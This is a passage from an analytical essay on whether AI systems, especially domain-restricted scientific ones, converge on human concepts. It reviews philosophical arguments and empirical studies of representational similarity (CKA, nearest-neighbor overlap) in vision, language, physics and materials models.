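Franklin-Hall doesn't discuss AI, but her account suggests comparing a system's aims and capacities with those of human scientists. Developers have a good deal of control over the aims. A system trained to predict melting points, strengths and conductivities has much the same task as a materials scientist. In its aims, it may be a closer neighbor to the scientist than most people are.

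Capacities are harder to match. People group things partly because they can't remember every individual. A system with far more memory could behave like the scientist who wants every detail, and treat each crystal, with its own defects, as a separate case. It would still have to group things to predict samples it had never seen, but its groups might be much finer than ours. If each group fell entirely inside or outside the human category, the system could recover that category by merging groups. It couldn't do so if some groups straddled the boundary, as they do when the elements are grouped by density.

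Franklin-Hall also assumes that inquirers agree about the basic features of things. She sets aside artificial features such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. This assumption seems harmless for human scientists, but an AI system gets its features from its sensors and training, so an argument for convergence must also establish agreement about features.

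Ludwig raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has an objective way to measure how close two agents are. Franklin-Hall relies on intuition, and her wombat example works because one inquirer shares nearly all our aims and the other almost none. Real inquirers share some aims and not others, and someone has to decide which ones matter and how to weigh aims against abilities. A Tzeltal classifier's nearest neighbors are people in the next village, and relative to a range that narrow, even *tsa' wakax* might count as a natural kind. Franklin-Hall's theory also doesn't determine whether the range includes a system that shares a chemist's aims but has a million times the memory, so only evidence about the categories such systems use could settle the matter.

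### Building systems that disagree

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis make a similar point with examples of modelers that don't converge. The post *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes nearly all convergence to similarities between the modelers. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept "laptop". If defenders dismiss every such case by saying the modelers weren't similar enough, the hypothesis risks shrinking to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

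The post's most useful example is a game played on a board of six rows of six pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can flip the color of the pixel under it. The score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half. A program can play perfectly with 72 rules, one for each pixel and color, or with four rules if it has the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Training will favor the shorter program if it penalizes length, but may not otherwise.

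Categories also depend on the modeler's goals. Suppose another player scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. Although it sees the same board and faces the same pressure to be brief, it will probably learn "rim" and "center" and have no use for "top half". Similarly, honeybees have a category for the dance that indicates nectar at a certain distance, and people learned it only because some spent years studying bees.

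One commenter who defended the hypothesis agreed that modelers need a shared environment but rejected the other conditions. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. On this view, different sensors delay convergence without preventing it. The commenter also answered the worry that the hypothesis is trivial by saying that it would count against the hypothesis if generally capable systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge. A modeler that reasons without abstractions is very inefficient, and one that uses abstractions that don't fit the world gets things wrong, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use the natural ones. In the game, for example, the rule-by-rule program needs two million rules for a board of a thousand by a thousand pixels, while the other program still needs only four.

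This reply works better against the example of the long program than against the example of different goals. "Top half" is simple and correct for one player and useless to the other, however large the board. The commenter answers that goals have to demand fairly general abilities, and that narrower systems will use only some of the available natural abstractions. This restriction is reasonable, but a domain-restricted system is narrow by design. Even if the hypothesis is true, a task-giver would still need to know that the words in a specification are among the abstractions this particular system uses. Materials science is much broader than flipping pixels, so the overlap may be large, but the reply doesn't show that it is.

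Another commenter pointed out that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would learn the other's regions. Systems that deal with people may acquire human categories in the same way. Developers of a domain-restricted system deliberately keep people out of its domain, so they can't rely on this pressure to teach it a category that exists only because of human goals. The same commenter observed that different cultures have measured length in meters, yards and cubits, so distance is a natural abstraction and the meter isn't. Units are less of a problem for task specifications, since a person can define them by a physical standard.

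The post also reports a suggestion from Alex Altair, another researcher, that could make the idea of a range more precise. Perhaps small changes in a system's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in abstractions requires enormously different goals. To prove this, researchers would need measures of similarity for both goals and abstractions, and the post's author had found no work on this. Such work would supply something close to the measure of distance that Ludwig found missing from Franklin-Hall's account.

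### Scale and instruments

In her 2026 essay *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg argues that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, without smooth transitions between them. For instance, the wave theory of light is supposed to reduce to the simpler ray theory when the wavelength is very short. But where rays come to a focus, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need special approximations to extract the actual pattern of fringes from the wave theory. A system that had learned ray concepts couldn't reach wave concepts by gradually refining them. Stakenborg therefore expects that systems trained only on cosmological data or quantum simulations might form categories with no everyday counterpart. She also argues that even the variables of thermodynamics depend on an observer's choice of coarse-graining.

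This is a serious objection to the idea that all minds approach one complete description of reality. It is a weaker objection to specifying tasks in convergent abstractions, because a task usually concerns a particular scale. A request for a building material requires "solid" and "pressure" to be stable categories for matter in bulk, which they can be even if they mean nothing inside an atom. Stakenborg herself allows that convergence may be strong across many scales that matter to people. The objection applies more strongly to tasks that span several scales. In nanotechnology, for example, an engineer may specify what a device should do in bulk while the system designs it atom by atom. The specification then depends on a reliable connection between the terms for bulk behavior and the terms for atoms.

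Her point about human instruments applies well beyond laboratory data. Cameras record roughly the band of light that people can see, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for a particle that their theory had already predicted. Pooling data from every instrument would give a system more of the world, but still only as people measure it. If networks trained on such data agree, they may agree because they share human sources. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a related point about the claim that neural networks are converging on a single model of reality. The mathematics behind that claim only compares relations among a network's representations, so agreement is equally compatible with the view that categories are useful compressions.

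An unsigned comment on Stakenborg's essay offers some experimental evidence for and against her position. The commenter had trained a system on which items occur close together in time. When the system could memorize its data, it reached 97% accuracy in training, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. When the same design was trained on a body of text too large to memorize, accuracy fell to 42.75%, but the system's concepts applied to novels it had never seen. This supports Stakenborg's view that convergence isn't automatic, and also fits the argument that pressure to compress produces shared concepts. Against her position, the commenter reported that the same method worked on both text and gene activity, where it raised a score from 0.534, close to chance, to 0.902 out of 1. The commenter took this as a sign that structure in the world matters as well as shared data. These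 are one person's unreviewed results, with too little detail for others to check.

The distinction between having a category and applying it also matters for the argument about instruments. People built thermometers because they cared about heat, but the temperature of a sample doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Human choices about what to measure can limit which concepts a system learns without making those concepts interest-relative. These choices may even help a task-giver, since a system trained on chemists' measurements is more likely to share chemists' categories. A drawback is that the data also carry some information about the chemists. If painkillers and explosives make up a much larger share of a database than of possible compounds, a capable system could infer something about the people who compiled it.

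## Do separately trained neural networks come to represent the world alike?

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems share categories comes from general vision and language models trained on huge collections of photographs and text. Their data contain a great deal about people, unlike the data a domain-restricted system, such as one for chemistry, might use. But shared data should make agreement easier, so if even these networks represented things very differently, we would have little reason to expect a chemistry system to share our categories.

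### How to compare two networks

A representation is the list of numbers a trained network uses internally to encode an input. To compare two networks, researchers treat each input's representation as a point in space and check whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. They can't compare the numbers directly because the two lists don't correspond and may differ in length, with 768 numbers per input in one network and 4,096 in the other, for example.

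One common measure is nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input, researchers list its k nearest neighbors in each network, count the inputs that appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure that takes all the similarities into account. For each network, researchers make a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs and center it by subtracting averages. If K₁ and K₂ are the centered tables,

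CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale.

Suppose two networks place six words along a line:

| | dog | wolf | car | truck | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

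In both networks, dog is nearest to wolf, car to truck and rose to tulip, so the overlap for k = 1 is a perfect 1. But Network A puts vehicles between animals and flowers, while Network B puts flowers in the middle. For points on a line, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions, and here it is only 0.25 because the groups are arranged differently.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

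The current debate starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which claims that networks with different training data and objectives are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of one world, and better networks recover more of that world from either.

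Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using nearest-neighbor overlap and found that models that solved more of a set of visual tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given only the captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbors with the vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same 1,024 pairs with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The score was 0.135 for k = 10, meaning that the two networks shared, on average, between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbors. That is well above the roughly one-tenth of a neighbor expected by chance, but far from complete agreement.

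Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. They acknowledge that different sensors can record different things. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not color. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly because the underlying theory assumes that every sensor preserves all the information about an event, which captions don't.

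### Correcting for chance

Some of the apparent convergence could come from the networks' size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA between two unrelated networks is above zero, and that it rises as the networks represent each input with more numbers. Researchers also don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 12 have 384 pairs, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper networks have more.

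Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with a random one, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance can produce. They set a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, gave any score below it a zero, and rescaled the rest:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

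Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, with little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

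*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the overlap between two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with capability. Agreement weakened both locally and globally when the distances also had to match.

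In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared by two networks' trees. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly duplicated the local one.

Their objection to Gröger and colleagues is that the CKA produced by chance varies from layer to layer, and the threshold for the best match tends to follow the layers where chance CKA is highest, even if the best match is elsewhere. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the larger model looks less similar after calibration. If the layer that produced its 0.35 had a threshold of only 0.10, its calibrated score would be 0.28, and the larger model would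 still score higher.

Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models against 17 vision models. The trend here is the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over the vision models:

| Language model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
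| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Real convergence is unlikely to produce a reversed trend in one family of networks and an almost perfect forward trend in another. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

Their own evidence has weaknesses too. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. Omitting a preprocessing step that trims extreme values changed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbor overlap. It is worrying that such a routine choice can reverse the growth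 of neighbor overlap, because that growth is the one finding all these groups accept.

### Broad categories and fine detail

Koepke and colleagues questioned how much the neighbor overlap means. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two networks may have the same nearest neighbor for a car because the collection contains only one other car. With millions of pictures, they may have different but sensible neighbors, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

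When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between networks trained on the same kind of input stayed stable as the collection grew. Overlap had tended to increase with stronger language models, but this trend leveled off in recent ones. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the detail within them differently.

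Shi and colleagues replied that overlap falls as the collection grows at least partly because of how it is measured. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbors are much closer to the input, so it is harder for two models to agree on them. Koepke and colleagues had themselves found that overlap stays stable if the number of neighbors compared grows in proportion to the collection.

This explains the fall but doesn't show that the models agree in fine detail. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, enlarging a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between copies of one small language model, trained from different random starting points, hardly changed. So sufficiently similar networks can pass the harder test, but vision and language models mostly don't.

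How much agreement between networks is needed depends on the task. Agreement on broad categories might be enough for a request that only needs to distinguish metals from liquids, but a request that depends on whether very stiff pitch counts as a solid needs agreement on fine detail.

### Untrained networks can be more alike

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less similar to each other than untrained versions of the same models. If networks become alike by learning about the world, training should presumably make them more similar. The study gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. For the 14 smaller models, average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random, untrained parameters. Nearest-neighbor overlap was also lower between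 trained models, at 0.435 against 0.592, so the result isn't specific to CKA.

Usama and Chang think the models start out similar because they are all transformers, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own ways of computing. They attribute the remaining similarity to shared architecture and the shared statistics of human language. The trained models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), which is odd if similarity comes from representing reality correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

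The comparison with untrained models may depend on which layers are averaged. In the layers before a model's internal state begins to indicate whether it will answer correctly, the trained models' CKA was 0.875, about the same as the untrained average. In later layers it was 0.274.

All the models also received the same text. Even random networks can represent similar texts similarly, because some of the similarity in the input carries over into their representations. Shared input is a less plausible explanation for the similarity between vision and language models, because one network receives only a picture and the other only a caption. Their representations overlap more than they do when the captions are shuffled, so the models must have learned something about which pictures and captions go together. Usama and Chang's result is a good reason to distrust high similarity scores between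 language models, but it doesn't show that all convergence comes from architecture.

### The models share human data

The networks' representations could still reflect human choices about data, as Stakenborg argued about scientific instruments. A vision model and a language model might both group dogs with wolves because the animals are alike or because people photograph and write about them in similar ways, and the overlap would be the same in either case.

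Using different datasets doesn't remove this problem. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection. The combined network still performed well, although one of the original networks had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. This is impressive evidence that the networks' representations are compatible, but people took and labeled both sets of pictures.

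The same problem affects comparisons with the brain. Artificial networks also align with brain activity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this may be because both face similar tasks and data. Developers train networks to do the same visual tasks that people evolved to do, such as recognizing objects. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 paper by Zeyu Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap in data and tasks makes models similar.

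In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) defend the idea that the networks' representations have something real in common. They propose that networks learn which objects have which attributes. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so any good network would place them close together, even if networks weight the attributes differently and therefore differ in how they arrange objects overall. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. These features often matched across models better than the original representations did.

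They also found that language models and text embedding models, which turn passages into points that can be compared, agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Their explanation is that more examples of a word reduce the noise in its representation, with the error shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the word's frequency. A word four times as common would have about half the error.

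Word frequency is a reasonable explanation for why models agree more about some concepts than others, but it depends on what people write about. Two models may agree about "gold" and disagree about an obscure alloy because people have written more about gold, even if the alloy is just as physically distinct. A domain-restricted system trained on other data would learn a different set of concepts well.

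The models have so much in common that these results can't distinguish the convergent abstraction hypothesis from the stronger claim that nearly any capable modeler would find the same categories. Networks trained on physical measurements or simulations, with as little human selection as possible, would provide better evidence.

### Similar geometry and shared categories

Even perfect similarity between representations wouldn't show that two networks have the same category. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog or a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it might represent anything that looks a certain way. A record of what activates the state is consistent with both interpretations, and finding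 the same pattern in a second network doesn't rule out either one.

The same difficulty arises with "solid". Two networks could both place steel, glass, pitch, honey and water along a line in that order, with identical spacing, and every similarity measure would give them a perfect score. But they might still draw the boundary between solid and liquid in different places, so that one treats pitch as a solid when it predicts whether a structure will stand, while the other treats it as a liquid.

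Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared category either. The two networks with six words had a CKA of only 0.25, but both separated animals, vehicles and flowers perfectly. Shi and colleagues found a more extreme case in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. With unlimited data and no penalty on large parameters, pairs of training runs produced the same reconstructions, but none of 500 such pairs met the researchers' standard for agreement in neighbors, distances or CKA. This is possible because one run can stretch its internal space in some direction as long as its output stage undoes the stretching.

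Whether such stretching counts as a real difference depends on the question being asked. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone who says two representations are equivalent must state which changes they regard as only changes of description. Rotating a representation preserves the distances between its points, but stretching it in one direction changes them. A simple linear readout can recover a category after either change, so two networks may fail a test that compares distances even though they would classify every sample identically.

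Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and recommend studying the mechanisms inside networks. For a task stated in terms of solids, researchers would have to find the state that a system uses to predict whether a material holds its shape, then check how that state responds to pitch.

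## Do systems trained only on physical data find the variables physicists use?

General vision and language models share so much human data that their agreement is weak evidence about a chemistry system. Researchers have also trained smaller networks on physical measurements alone, mostly simulated ones, and these networks are much closer to a domain-restricted system.

Such a network can match a physicist's predictions, the number of variables the physicist uses, or the variables themselves. With a swinging pendulum, for example, both might correctly predict where the arm will be in a second, and each might need exactly two numbers to do it. But the physicist's numbers are the arm's angle and angular velocity, while the network's could be some mixture of the two. If a task specification requires the arm to move slower than 90 degrees per second, the system needs the angular velocity itself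 or a reliable way to calculate it from the numbers it uses.

### The solar system seen from Earth

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a network that compresses observations into a few numbers and then answers questions using only those numbers. In the best-known test, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet could store two numbers and update them each week only by adding a constant.

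After training, the two numbers were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, which SciNet had never received. Much of this apparent repeat of Copernicus's discovery came from the rule about adding a constant. From Earth, Mars appears to slow down and sometimes move backwards. From the Sun, with the circular orbits used in the simulation, Earth advances about 6.9 degrees every week and Mars about 3.7. Requiring constant steps therefore steers the network towards angles measured from the Sun. Iten and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as a good representation is the researchers' choice, not a property of the physical system.

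The same rule explains why SciNet found combinations of the angles. The sum of the two angles advances by about 10.6 degrees a week and their difference by about 3.2, so a network that stores the sum and the difference follows the rule as well as one that stores each angle separately. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test with a network that learned the variables and their equation of change together, and also found linear combinations.

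SciNet got closer to textbook variables in another test. Given the positions of a damped pendulum, it stored the frequency and the damping in separate neurons and left a spare neuron unused. For simple quantum systems, its prediction errors stopped falling once it had two numbers for one qubit and six for two qubits, which matches the number of variables in quantum theory. In these tests, the researchers encouraged the network to store statistically independent quantities, and they assumed that the physical quantities varied independently in the training data. Real measurements often violate this assumption. For example, metals with higher melting points also tend to be stiffer.

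### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, used raw video of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, though two are enough to describe a simple pendulum. Their network compressed each pair of frames and used the result to predict the next pair.

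They then estimated how many independent variables the compressed states contained. If the states lie along a line, doubling the distance from one state doubles the number of other states within that distance. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. This method gave four variables for a rigid double pendulum, which is correct because the pendulum has two angles and two angular velocities.

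They rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. The network didn't discover this pairing, and it doesn't suit every system. For example, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) gives three dimensions for the flow of fluid behind a cylinder. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) compares two methods whose unrounded estimates for the double pendulum were 4.02 and 3.52, so the count doesn't depend entirely on the rounding.

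Knowing the number of variables, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to compress the states into exactly that many. The resulting variables were not the familiar angles and velocities, which the researchers could recover only by training another network on labeled examples. With labels for 30% of the data, that network's typical error for the single pendulum was about 6 degrees in the angle and 43 degrees per second in the angular velocity. The learned variables contained information about the pendulum's speed, but a readout with that much error would be a poor way to enforce a limit of 90 degrees per second.

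Later researchers tried to make the variables more orderly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* added constraints that made the variables change smoothly over time, and found that the state space was highly disorganized without those constraints. The variables in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* were also continuous, and one fell as the pendulum's angle rose, but they did not correspond directly to the standard quantities humans use. The paper's explanation is that a system's state variables aren't unique.

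### Why more data does not separate the variables

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this problem for unsupervised learning, in which a network gets observations without labels. Suppose that two hidden factors, z₁ and z₂, produce everything the network observes. They vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

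u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows u and v can work out z₁ and z₂, so the new pair explains every observation equally well. Both pairs imply exactly the same data, so even unlimited data wouldn't let a search for independent factors distinguish them. Rotating the original pair by any angle gives another such pair, so there are infinitely many. The proof extends this to independent factors with other continuous distributions by reshaping each factor into a standard form, rotating, and reversing the reshaping.

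Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its random starting point and training settings than on the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The same difficulty arises with the rotating gear's speed and temperature. The natural latent theorem doesn't remove it, because a mixture can contain the same information as the original variables.

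The impossibility result applies to learners that assume nothing beyond independence, and later researchers have shown which further assumptions are enough to recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) assumed that the learner also observes a variable such as the time or a class label, and that the factors' distributions change sufficiently with it. Suppose the variance of z₁ is 1 in winter and 4 in summer, and the variance of z₂ is always 1. In summer, u and v are correlated, with covariance (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, so a learner that requires independence in both seasons can reject them. Locatello and colleagues (2020) assumed that observations come in pairs and that only some of the factors differ within a pair. Ahuja and colleagues (2023) considered interventions, in which an experimenter fixes one factor while the others vary.

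Results of this kind usually leave the order and scale of the factors undetermined, which is fairly harmless because units are conventional. The assumptions are plausible for a laboratory system, since it can run experiments and watch how samples change. But somebody has to decide what counts as changing one factor. Heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure, while heating it under a movable piston increases its volume. A system that learns from human experiments therefore gets some of its variables from the way people built the apparatus.

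### Ellipses and forces

Predicting orbits is a good test of whether accurate predictions lead to the right variables, because those variables have been known for centuries. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated motions of 10 million solar systems, giving it only positions at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

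In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network organized around these quantities should rely on them when it learns something new from a few examples. They tested their network by training it further on a few examples of invented quantities that were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The network's answers were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

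They also gave the network 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they searched for formulas that matched the network's predictions of the force's strength. The true strength is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

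The comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could hardly have inferred that mass from positions. But if that were the only problem, the predicted forces should still have been inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and the formulas show no such pattern.

Similar tests with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn mainly the distinctions their predictions require. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had done little to make the networks distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a network may be able to predict positions accurately without a full account of force.

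In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, a linear readout of the bins' positions reached an R² of only about 0.86, so the network probably lacked a map accurate enough to calculate distances.

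In their own simulations, Liu and colleagues supplied exact coordinates and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up into wildly wrong orbits. They also varied how many past positions a model could see, then tested how well a linear readout could recover physical quantities from its internal states:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the parameters of the ellipse |
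|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long view of the past, the models appear to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, they calculated something very close to Newton's force. This is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

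A model given only two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Because every orbit in the simulation had the same central mass, the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and the model had to calculate it to predict accurately. By limiting the inputs, the researchers had therefore come close to supplying the concept of force themselves.

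The models that saw more past positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the models with the most accurate predictions would therefore get the ones that represent force less precisely. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based models to work better in situations unlike their training data, but describe this as speculation.

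Giving models more direct help with physics improves their predictions but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit models to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as position. Adding this target lowered the average squared position error over five training runs from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. But angular momentum did better than a non-conserved comparison quantity in only three of the five runs, so it isn't clear that conservation caused the improvement.

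Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, with 25 labeled forces per orbit. They scored each model by the cosine between the predicted and true force directions, which equals 1 when the two match exactly. The plain model averaged 0.337. The best of nine versions, which used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal states change over time, reached 0.544. Each version was trained only once. In the forecasting tests, more accurate predictions did not reliably follow physical laws more closely. Angular momentum drifted more in the version with the most accurate positions than in a simpler version.

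### Do the systems agree with each other?

Even if networks don't find a physicist's variables, they might all find the same alternative. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many networks on standard physics problems from different random starting points. The networks' theories tended to converge as the training data included more physical systems, although they sometimes split into distinct groups.

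On textbook mechanics problems, the networks favored either a complete Hamiltonian description or a complete Lagrangian one. The Hamiltonian version describes motion with positions, momenta and usually the total energy. The Lagrangian version uses positions, velocities and usually the difference between kinetic and potential energy. Physicists can translate between the two, and in ordinary cases both make identical predictions. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description still worked. Fu and colleagues had designed the networks around these two frameworks, so the experiment is better evidence about which existing theory training favors than about whether a network would invent either one.

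Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, looked for convergence in world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. Their models learned five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and handling a rope. Each model combined a fixed vision network with a newly trained predictor. The researchers compared the predictors' internal states using nearest-neighbor overlap.

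Overlap with the reference model usually dropped at the start of training and then often rose again, especially for predictors attached to vision transformers. This suggests that similarities between the predictors did not simply come from the vision networks. A predictor attached to ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed different throughout. Its weaker performance can't fully explain this, because in one maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the models that converged.

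Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters between them. One combination of the predictors for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision transformers, succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall. But when the first half came from the predictor for MAE, a third vision transformer, and the second half from SigLIP's, success was 72% in the maze and zero with the wall, although MAE's own predictor succeeded with the wall more than half the time. All these vision networks first trained on pictures that people supplied, so the models are only partly a test of learning from physical data.

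### Models of molecules and materials

The existing systems most similar to a domain-restricted chemistry system are scientific models trained on molecules, crystals and proteins. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, mostly scientific models and a few general language models. Some of the scientific models received the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others received text strings that list a molecule's atoms and bonds.

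The more accurately a materials model predicted energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. For small molecules, the agreement between some text-based and three-dimensional models was higher than the highest reported between vision and language models. The two kinds of input contain much of the same information here because the molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of bonds largely determines where the atoms are.

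Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated that the representations needed about five variables for the small molecules and about ten for a more varied set of materials, with fairly little difference between models. As with the pendulum videos, the agreement is only on the number of variables, which doesn't show whether they correspond to anything a chemist would name.

Human choices still shaped what these models learned. Many of the materials models trained on overlapping databases of energies that people had calculated with approximate quantum methods. On familiar kinds of material, two models that shared only their training data were more alike than two that shared only their architecture. A model called MACE-OFF also had representations unlike those of the other accurate models, even though it predicted the energies of small molecules well.

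The results were very different when Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large, complex molecules unlike the materials most of them had trained on. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information, and models with similar architectures grouped together. The models agreed largely because they had all lost the same important details. New materials are one of the main reasons to build a domain-restricted system, but when several systems represent a new material alike, a developer can't take this as evidence that they represent it correctly.

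## Would any capable modeler have the concepts of object, temperature and structure?

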